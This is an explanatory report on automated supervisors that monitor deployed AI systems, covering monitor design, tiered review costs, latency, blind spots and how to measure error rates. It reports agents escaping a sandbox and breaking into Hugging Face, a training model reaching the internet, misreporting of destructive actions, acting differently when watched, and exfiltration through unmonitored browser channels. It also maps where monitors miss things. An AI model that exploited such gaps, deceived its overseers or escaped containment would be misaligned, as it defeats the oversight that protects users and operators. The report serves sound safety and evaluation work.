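# Using AI to supervise deployed AI systems: feasibility, error rates and standards of evidence

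## What is an automated supervisor, and how does it work?

An automated supervisor is a program that checks the work of a deployed AI system, meaning one in real use. The deployed system might be a chatbot that answers customers, an agent that edits a company's code, or a medical model that proposes a diagnosis. The supervisor compares what the system writes or does with a written rule and marks what looks wrong. In many recent designs, both programs run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude.

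A failure is an output or action that breaks the rule, and a flag is the supervisor's mark. A harmful chatbot answer is not a failure if no rule forbids it, and even a perfect supervisor would let it through.

Developers also test AI systems before release. But those tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same system can respond differently to the same input on another occasion, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Systems therefore still need checking after release, and people struggle to keep pace. Some products already use software to do the checking. In Claude Code, a tool in which a Claude model writes and runs programs, users could approve the model's actions one at a time. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in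 Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would take over by default on four of its subscription plans.

### One item, from capture to consequence

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system in which a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters, runs a diagnosis from the patient's first vague complaint. At each step the model writes out its reasoning and a question. It answers the question itself if medical knowledge is enough, and passes it to a physician if the answer needs an examination or a laboratory test. A supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, runs alongside the diagnostic model and is meant to recognise when a case has become too dangerous for that model to continue.

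The supervisor first captures messages from the diagnostic model's event bus, the internal channel on which the parts of the system post them. It receives the current block of reasoning, the questions with their answers, and whatever the physician enters, such as a potassium reading of 6.8 mmol/L or the text of a CT report, as each is posted. Capture is easy here because one team built everything, but it can be the hard part in larger organisations. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that logging across distributed infrastructure is difficult, and that they often cannot see what an outside supplier's application does with their data.

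The next stage is selecting context, because a single step rarely means much alone. One danger sign in the *DxDirector* rules is high potassium together with changes on the ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A potassium reading of 6.8 meets only one of those two criteria. The ECG result may have come in several steps earlier, so the supervisor's prompt also includes the patient's complaint, the facts gathered so far and the current diagnostic goal.

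The supervisor then compares the item with the rules. Xu and colleagues compiled their rule set from the policies of top-tier Chinese hospitals, and medical specialists reviewed it. The rules cover unstable vital signs, critical test results, time-critical conditions such as stroke and sepsis, and safety or legal matters such as suicidal intent or signs of child abuse. They also cover steps outside the diagnostic model's role, such as starting a prescription. Each rule has a machine-readable definition with thresholds, a severity class, and a field indicating whether a physician must step in.

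A separate ranking model scores the full set of rules against the current input, and GPT-4o's prompt includes only the ten closest matches, written as short testable checks. This keeps the prompt manageable, but if a relevant rule ranks below tenth, the supervisor judges the case without it.

The verdict is either green or red, and red is the flag. A red verdict automatically stops the diagnostic model from planning further steps or recommending tests, so the model may only summarise. The physician then gets a card with the complaint, the latest facts and the matched rules, and takes over the case. The model stays idle until the physician acknowledges the handover, and a log records the inputs, rule matches, times and acknowledgement.

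Other supervisors divide the work differently. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its own staff use sends moderate-severity alerts to internal safety and security teams for review, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In Claude Code, the supervisor blocks any action it flags, and the agent looks for another approach. After repeated blocks, the tool goes back to asking the user, as The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported when the feature appeared.

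### What a supervisor reads, and what kind of program it is

The simplest supervisors read only outputs, meaning the text that a user would see. This is seldom enough for supervising an agent, because agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to delete a file, send a message or run a command. An agent's closing message may not reflect these calls accurately. For example, an agent could write "I tidied up the folder" after making a tool call that erased a database. A supervisor that reads the tool calls has a chance of catching this.

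Anthropic describes two checks in Claude Code, one on what the agent reads and one on what it does. The first scans files, web pages and other tool results for text meant to hijack the agent, and attaches a warning before the agent reads them. The second judges each action before it runs. According to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), it reviews the conversation and blocks actions that go beyond the task, target infrastructure it does not recognise as trusted, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read.

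Some supervisors also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because a bad plan may show up there before the model acts on it. The *DxDirector* supervisor relies partly on this reasoning. It is unclear how far such text can be trusted. Rao and colleagues cite research that found early promise in monitoring it and called for more work on how to do so. They also cite the worry that a model might appear cooperative when observed and behave differently when detection is unlikely.

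Supervisors also differ in how they reach a verdict. A rule engine applies fixed conditions that a person wrote in advance, such as blocking any command that touches a certain folder or flagging any heart rate above a certain number. It is fast and always gives the same answer for the same input, but it misses anything its author did not foresee. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples, as a spam filter does. It typically returns a score, and somebody must choose the threshold for flagging an item. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the rule in ordinary words together with the item and replies with a verdict. It can apply rules that nobody could write out as fixed conditions, such as "does this action match what the user asked for?", but its verdict may change with the wording of its instructions, or from one run to the next even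 when the wording stays the same.

In practice, designers mix these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the user's fixed "deny" and "ask" rules before the model-based check. The *DxDirector* supervisor gives numerical thresholds to a language-model judge. Names are also an unreliable guide to the method used. Anthropic calls Claude Code's model-based check a "transcript classifier", although at launch it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model.

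### Checking before and checking after

Checking an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but the deployed system has to wait, and the supervisor has to decide without knowing the outcome. Reviewing it afterwards lets the supervisor consider the whole episode without time pressure, but this helps only if someone can reverse the damage or learn from it. Banks use both methods against fraud, stopping some payments as they happen and reversing others later. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviews actions afterwards, though SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter delay could eventually allow it to check them in advance. The *DxDirector* supervisor falls between these approaches, since it reads each step as it appears and a red verdict prevents the steps that would have followed.

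Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, attach two words to roughly this difference. They complain that laws and standards, the EU's AI Act among them, speak of "oversight" and "control" without keeping them apart. Control, in their account, is operational. It acts before or during the system's operation, and its aim is to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the event or a matter of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only where it can set off a control. An anomaly detector that alerts an engineer prevents nothing if the engineer has no means of stopping the machine. (Their umbrella term, "supervision", takes in human managers, audits and liability law, so it is much wider than an automated supervisor.)

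On these definitions, the check in Claude Code is control and OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor is oversight. *DxDirector* has elements of both, since its halt is control and its log is oversight. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspector performs oversight if one treats the line and the inspector as two systems, but is part of the system's control if one treats them as a single system. They regard this as a choice for management to make and document, and one with practical effects. The choice also matters for AI products, because a company promises much more when it describes a built-in program as a check on its product than when it describes the same program as a component.

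Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the one thing oversight cannot do without. For a rough measure of oversight when nothing better exists, they suggest multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates. Suppose a supervisor reads half of all items and catches 80% of the failures among them, and staff fix 90% of what it catches. If failures are as common in the unread half as in the half it read, about a third of all failures are fixed (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36), so a high detection rate alone doesn't show that most failures get fixed.

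### What NIST found about monitoring practice

The broadest survey of how organisations check deployed systems is the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026. It covers more than automated supervisors, because it defines "monitoring" as any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial operation, whether by a person or a program. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and one for members of its AI Consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. In parallel, the team collected 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

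The result is six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- security: does it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it keep to laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

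A supervisor that compares single items with a written rule is best suited to checking functionality, security and compliance. It is much less useful for large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues cite harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any individual case, and checking items one at a time will not find such harm.

On monitoring methods, the report mainly found gaps. Participants said there were no trusted standards or guidelines, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools on offer. Some did not know what should happen after a tool detected an anomaly. One open question the report lists is how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Because the report records what practitioners said and wrote, it cannot show how well any particular supervisor works. Its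 literature cut-off was June 2025, before the launch of Claude Code's automated check. It is still good evidence that an organisation buying or building a supervisor in that period had no agreed standard to judge it by.

One barrier on NIST's list bears directly on supervisors: the shortage of good "ground truth", items for which somebody has established the right answer.

### The four possible outcomes

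Scoring a supervisor requires knowing the right answer for each item. This is usually a reference label, which is a human expert's judgement of whether the item is a failure. Comparing the supervisor's verdict with the reference label gives four possible outcomes. In the following invented example, experts have labelled 1,000 items and found 100 failures.

| | Expert: failure | Expert: acceptable |
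|---|---|---|
| Supervisor flags the item | Caught failure: 90 | False flag: 45 |
| Supervisor does not flag it | Missed failure: 10 | Correct pass: 855 |

Four rates follow from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the supervisor flags: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable items that it leaves unflagged: 855 / (855 + 45) = 95%.
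- Precision is the share of flags that are real failures: 90 / (90 + 45), or about 67%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are real failures: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on the ratio of failures to acceptable items in the test.

To test the *DxDirector* supervisor, Xu and colleagues took 500 cases from three diagnostic datasets and added red-level dangers to them, for instance an alarming laboratory result or a legal problem. They report a precision of 92.47%, a recall of 98.59% and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 95.43%. For every 100 dangerous cases, the supervisor caught about 99 and also flagged about eight cases that were not dangerous.

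The main text doesn't report the specificity or the number of acceptable cases, and neither can be worked out from the published figures. If 250 of the 500 cases were acceptable, there were about 20 false flags and the specificity was about 92%. If only 100 were acceptable, there were about 32 false flags and the specificity was about 68%. In a hospital, the second supervisor would wrongly flag acceptable cases about four times as often as the first. The researchers also planted the dangers themselves, and a planted danger may be easier to spot than one that builds up over a real consultation. The figures describe the whole pipeline, so they cannot show whether a miss came from the ranking model, which picks the ten rules, or from GPT-4o.

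Xu and colleagues also ran the system on ten real emergency patients, and it raised the alarm for all ten. This is encouraging about sensitivity, but the test couldn't measure false flags because every patient was in danger. A supervisor that returned red for everyone would have done equally well. The sample is also small, so a supervisor that catches only three in four such emergencies would still catch all ten about once in every eighteen tests.

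## Can automated supervisors review everything a deployed system does?

Software can already read nearly everything a deployed system does. OpenAI runs a model over about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). People can review far less. In Anthropic's equivalent pipeline, human reviewers get through roughly thirty summaries a week.

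Even if an automated supervisor reads everything a deployed system does, four limits keep it from fully reviewing it all. Computing cost limits how capable a model the operator can afford to run on every item. A correct verdict can be useless if it comes after the damage is done. The supervisor can judge only the evidence it receives, and people can follow up only a limited number of flags. Easing one limit can tighten another. For example, a more suspicious supervisor catches more failures but also gives people more flags to check.

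### Tiered review and its cost

Most items in most deployments are harmless, so running the best available model on all of them wastes money. In tiered review, a cheap check reads every item and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger model, which clears most of them and sends the rest to a person. The average cost per item is

c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₂c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of checking one item at the first, second and third tier. The share of all items that reach the second tier is f₁, and the share of all items that reach the third is f₂.

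Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives a million answers a day. A small classifier checks every answer, at a hundredth of a cent each, and passes 5% of them to a larger model, which checks those for one cent each. The larger model sends 200 answers a day, or 0.02% of the total, to a person who is paid $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each.

| Tier | Items a day | Cost per item | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
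| Small classifier | 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | $100 |
| Larger model | 50,000 | $0.01 | $500 |
| Person | 200 | $5 | $1,000 |

The formula gives 0.0001 + (0.05 × 0.01) + (0.0002 × 5) = $0.0016 per answer, or $1,600 a day. Running the larger model on every answer would cost $10,000 a day, and having people read every answer would cost $5 million. Human review accounts for $1,000 of the $1,600, although people read only one answer in 5,000. Halving the number of flags that reach them would save $500 a day, compared with $50 from halving the price of the classifier.

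The drawback of this tiered approach is that later tiers cannot catch failures the first tier misses. If the classifier forwards 95% of failures and the larger model flags 90% of those, only about 86% of failures reach a person. Designers therefore set the first tier to flag too much rather than too little, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

OpenAI described a more elaborate version on 29 October 2026. Its first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it works. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever that model flags, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. For sensitive workloads, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert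 a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish. Internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models go straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI also sends the second tier a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the chatbot example, this would add 47,500 items to the second tier and raise the daily cost by about 30%. Any single failure that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being sampled, but if they miss the same kind of failure 60 times, the chance that at least one instance is sampled is about 95%. The sample is therefore much better at exposing a recurring weakness in the first tier than at stopping a particular incident.

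### What running a supervisor costs

The most detailed published figures on added computation and refusals come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block exchanges about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that running the model with the original version took 23.7% more computation. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 additional refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

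*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed for supervision. Anthropic began with a single classifier that judged each reply together with its request, which used about 50% more compute than the older design. It then put a smaller model in front of this classifier. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per item and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second-stage model uses 1 unit of compute per item, the formula gives 0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the researchers report.

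The whole change cut costs by a factor of 5.4. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the cost of the second-stage classifier by a factor of three, so tiering accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. The probe reads numbers that the deployed model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues put the final system's compute at less than a fortieth of their single classifier's. The 2025 system used less compute than that classifier, so the saving against it is nearer 27-fold, and the new overhead is roughly 0.9% (23.7% × 1.5 / 40). Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give a similar figure of about 1%.

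In a trial on live traffic, the classifier flagged 0.05% of exchanges without blocking any. Some of those exchanges may have deserved a refusal, so the system would wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges a day for a service that handles a million.

These figures show that screening all traffic for a narrow set of dangers can be cheap, but they apply less well to other deployments. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually has no access to the internal numbers a probe needs, and judging whether a long series of agent actions stayed within its instructions takes more computation than recognising a forbidden topic. Storage adds to the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical, for example, for a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients to keep and process a record of every reasoning step and tool call. Searching old records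 can cost even more. OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of data from recent agent incidents costs the company more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

### When a stronger first tier works better

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system modelled on a hospital hierarchy, with language-model agents playing nurses, physicians and specialists on three tiers. Each agent rates the risk of a case, states its confidence and recommends whether to escalate. One recommendation to escalate is enough to send the case up a tier, though the higher tier can send it back. A final agent weighs all the opinions and gives a verdict.

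The researchers tested the system on five healthcare safety benchmarks, which are sets of test cases, not live hospital traffic. They claim it beat the next-best method on four of the five, by up to 8.2%. Some margins were small. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system scored 62.0 against the runner-up's 57.1 on medical triage, but 92.0 against 91.3 on a general safety benchmark, where the reported uncertainty was about two points either way.

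Removing the first tier hurt performance the most, and the system did better with the more advanced models in the early tiers. This is evidence against putting a small model first, but benchmark cases are chosen because they are hard, and in live traffic an advanced first-tier model would use most of its computation on harmless items. First-tier mistakes still matter most in live traffic, and an operator can guard against them with a low flagging threshold or a bigger model. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues used a low threshold, setting their small first-stage model to flag the vast majority of known attacks and leaving the second stage to sort out the false alarms.

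Kim and colleagues also found that their agents often asked for human help even when they were very confident, because they had judged the risk to be high. A system that escalates only uncertain cases would not send these cases to people.

### Delay

Checking each action before it runs slows long tasks. At one second per check, a task of 1,000 consecutive actions takes almost 17 minutes longer. Review after the fact also involves a delay. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's review of internal coding traffic arrived about 30 minutes after the event, and that risk scores in such pipelines can appear after a colleague has merged the agent's code.

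OpenAI has since reported faster results. In September 2026, a model in training got onto the live internet, and the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, with the training run still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The company also replayed its records of a July 2026 incident in which agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September case. OpenAI expanded the system after the July incident, so its designers knew what to look for, and Diario TI points out that nobody outside the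 company has published a validation of the result.

Eighteen minutes is fast enough to stop an attack that takes a day to build, but far too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending out confidential files with a single command. Actions like these therefore need to be checked before they run.

### Blind spots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls the third limit monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the deployed system as well as the supervisor, because even a perfect supervisor cannot assess an action that nobody recorded.

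Supervisors may lose some of their most useful evidence as models change. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that supervisors that read a model's written reasoning outperformed those that read only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), AISI judged that existing techniques largely work on today's systems. But it listed more than twenty ways they could degrade, since they rely on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in ordinary text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, the institute's tests of unreleased models indicated that several of these features were weakening. Some were weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Operators therefore cannot assume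 that a supervisor that worked on one model will work as well on the next.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that even very high coverage is inadequate for agents. If a monitor covers 99% of the pathways through which a system can act, and each action has a 1% chance of using an unmonitored pathway, the chance that at least one of n actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. Since agents often take hundreds of actions per task, McCann concludes that monitoring cannot be enough. He works at Mashin, Inc. and advocates a different architecture, but his argument should still be tested on its merits.

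The arithmetic is correct if gaps are random and independent, and all 100 actions would then be covered only 37% of the time. But an uncovered action does harm only if it is also a failure. If one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, and failures are no more common in the gap than elsewhere, the chance that 100 actions include an uncovered failure is about 0.01%.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and McCann's own example contradicts it. He describes an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter but whose web browser is unmonitored, so it can leak data by writing it into a web address. The filter checks every email and no browser requests, however many of each the agent makes. If 100 agents take 100 actions each, and one agent works entirely through the browser while the others use only email, coverage is still 99%. But 99 agents have every action checked, where the independent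 model would predict about 37, and the remaining agent has none checked.

The compounding formula therefore overstates how many tasks a fixed gap affects, and it doesn't show how serious the gap is for those tasks. An agent that keeps trying new routes after a refusal is likely to find the gap.

Random gaps and shared blind spots need different remedies. If one check misses a random 1% of actions, adding a second, independent check with the same gap would leave only 0.01% uncovered. When both checks share a blind spot, the operator has to list every route by which the system can act, and then monitor each route, close it or force it through a common checkpoint. McCann favours the checkpoint. In his design, programs can only request actions, and a single gate carries out or refuses each request. This solves the coverage problem but requires rebuilding most existing agent software. It does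 not show whether a permitted email gives away a secret, and McCann accepts that the gate would enforce a bad policy as written.

Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour. This gap was systematic, so better coverage of other traffic would not have helped. For the same reason, the 99.9% coverage of OpenAI's coding agents means little without knowing what the other 0.1% consists of.

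### Patterns across many items

Item-by-item checks miss more than harm spread thinly over many people. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current systems are also likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination visible only across a group of agents. Detecting either requires combining evidence from many items, sometimes from several companies. Srikumar and Nguyen note that these companies do not share their records.

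Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose one way to combine evidence within an organisation. A hospital, for example, may use the same language model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Kellogg and colleagues would group these tasks by the capability they share, summarisation, and pool the warning signs, whereas the usual approach would monitor each task separately.

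They illustrate the benefit with an imagined case in which each of the three tasks occasionally leaves out information, too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. The pooled records show that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the inputs fixes all three tasks. The proposal is plausible, but the researchers have not tested it in a hospital. They want very high-risk uses to keep their own monitoring.

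Pooling can hide problems too. Suppose ten equally busy tasks share a capability and each fails 1% of the time. If one task's failure rate rises to 5%, the pooled rate rises only to 1.4%, which could be mistaken for noise. A hospital would need to keep the separate figures alongside the pooled ones. Pooling reduces the number of monitoring schemes that staff must design and watch, but it doesn't reduce the work per item, because a supervisor still has to read each summary.

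### The people who handle the flags

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident involved far more material than the investigators could read closely. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI also supplied around 1,300 very long transcripts. Three investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. If they had divided the messages and files among themselves and done nothing but read them for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one.

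METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied for much of its analysis on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models. The investigators also adjusted their questions to what the tools could do. They merged two categories of message when their classifier could not reliably tell them apart, and they drew 30 agents' records at random to estimate how widely one agent's instructions had spread.

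Everyday review involves less material at once, but it is continuous. Reviewing the 200 daily flags in the chatbot example would take nearly 17 hours, which is more than two people's full-time work. Most of those flags may be false, because failures are rare. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of security-centre staff experience burnout, and add that analysts routinely miss critical signals. The burnout figure shows strain on the staff but does not measure how many real alerts they miss.

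An overloaded team can shorten its queue by raising the threshold, sampling the flags or dropping rules, but each of these means people find fewer failures. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn, in an analysis described by Help Net Security, that staff tend to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule against a rare disaster will look useless for years, so dropping it will seem sensible even if it is still needed. Srikumar and Nguyen instead propose deciding in advance where the risk lies, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored much more closely than one summarising meetings.

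More reviewers would not solve everything, because people may agree too readily with what a machine tells them, a tendency known as automation bias. It can lead a reviewer to confirm a false flag, or to overlook a real failure because the software gives a reassuring explanation for it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers see the second danger in code review, where an agent submits its work with its own account of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept that account. They also describe how, as agent-written code and tests fill a codebase, reviewers could gradually start to use them as the standard for what looks normal.

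There is still little evidence for these effects in AI supervision. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis relies on public descriptions of how companies work, not on observation of reviewers. Kellogg and colleagues list automation bias, over-reliance and loss of skill as reasons people may miss errors, and urge developers to experiment with countermeasures, but they do not measure any of the three. There is also some evidence that experts add a great deal. In a small part of their study, Kim and colleagues found that feedback from clinicians raised their system's accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%.

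An operator can measure how many failures its review process misses by planting known failures and tracking them through each stage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report what share of planted attacks reaches a human reviewer and what share of those the reviewer escalates. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If monitors flag 90% of attacks, filters keep 80% of those and reviewers recognise 70% of what they receive, the company acts on about half of the attacks.

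## How should a supervisor's error rates be measured and stated?

Accuracy, the share of all items a supervisor judges correctly, is the simplest summary of its performance, but it is almost useless when failures are rare. Suppose a deployed system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, and its supervisor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Failure | Acceptable | Total |
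|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The supervisor's accuracy is 99.0%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. And of the supervisor's 10,089 flags only 90 are real, so its precision is 0.9%. In general,

precision = sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, t the specificity and b the base rate. With b this small, the false flags swamp everything else. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only to 1.0%. For half the flags to be real, the supervisor could raise no more than 90 false flags among 999,900 acceptable outputs, which requires a specificity of about 99.991%.

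This matters even when failures are more common than one in 10,000. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested programs that look for invented references in academic papers and calculated what their precision would be if 2% of references were invented. About 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed half of the invented references.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging supervisors by the average of sensitivity and specificity, because neither depends on how many failures the test set contains. This average is sensible for comparing supervisors on test sets with different mixes, but it hides the large number of false flags in the table. The supervisor in the table has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. Raising its specificity from 99% to 99.99% would cut the false flags from 9,999 to about 100, but would raise its balanced accuracy by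 only about half a percentage point.

An operator therefore needs sensitivity and specificity separately, plus precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports the miss rate together with precision at a base rate of 8%. It describes that figure, which comes from malicious user requests, as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The choice of base rate matters because a monitor with 75% sensitivity and 70% precision at 8% would have a precision of about 21% if only 1% of items were failures.

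### Finding the failures a supervisor missed

People can find false flags by reviewing the flagged items. Misses are much harder to find because they are among the unflagged items, which nobody has a reason to open. In the example, the 989,911 unflagged items contain 10 failures, so a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them about 97% of the time. Reviewers would have to read roughly 256,000 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

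Finding no failures in a sample of unflagged items is also weak evidence that the supervisor misses few. Zero failures in 3,000 sampled items is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, or some 990 misses among all the unflagged items. The supervisor's 90 catches would then represent a sensitivity of only 8%.

Sensitivity calculated only from items people have already checked can be too high, because most of those items were flagged. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 patients screened for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan appears to have caught 50 of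 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in each group's patients without biopsies as in those with them, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, and the sensitivity is 57%.

This correction is right on average, but a single patient out of 500 would move the result by ten points. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two cancers among the 40 biopsies in the normal group and 87% with one. Operators have three main ways to get more evidence about misses, each with its own bias.

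Planting known failures can test the supervisor alone or the whole review process. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by projecting stored images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged 34% to contain a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags.

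Testing a supervisor on planted failures tends to overstate its sensitivity, because unrealistic failures are usually easier to catch. It also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found that monitors tested on injected faults transferred only weakly to natural faults, catching one of three fabricated results. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason to test on natural failures where any exist.

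A supervisor may flag a run that contains a planted fault without having noticed the fault, so each faulty run should be tested alongside a clean version. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' work on refunds and compared each faulty run with the same run without the fault. For 200 of the faults, the agent's final reply was unchanged, so a judge that read only the reply saw the same text in both versions. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. A judge with the same underlying model that read every step flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

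The failures and the clean items must also match in other respects, such as length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that failing runs in agent tests tend to be longer, so a program that only measures length can look like a good detector.

**Weighted sampling.** An operator can concentrate human labelling on the unflagged items that look most suspicious, then correct for the uneven selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does something similar each day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its policies. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from another model, with a small constant added to the score so that every item can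 be selected. Pinterest then divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item with a tenth of the chance counts ten times as much. With the same labelling budget, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher than when Pinterest weighted by views alone.

In the example with ten misses, the method works well if the scores are informative. Suppose eight of the ten are among the 9,899 items that make up the top-scoring 1% of unflagged items. With 3,000 labels, the operator could check 1,980 of those items and 1,020 of the remaining 980,012. The chance of finding at least one miss would rise from 3% to 83%.

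But the two low-scoring misses will almost never appear in the sample, and if one does, it will count as 961. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but most samples give a figure that is too low and a few give one that is far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found both patterns when it estimated how often language models write faulty code. If all ten misses had low scores, the chance of finding any would fall to about 1%, lower than with a plain random sample. This is likely when the sample is chosen using the supervisor's own scores, because its most confident mistakes get the lowest scores, so it is safer to use scores from a different model.

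**Independent incident reports.** Users, staff and outsiders sometimes notice failures without the supervisor's help, including kinds that nobody thought to plant in a test. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, relays OpenAI's claim that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were only three, a supervisor that catches half of all failures would have a one in eight chance of flagging them all.

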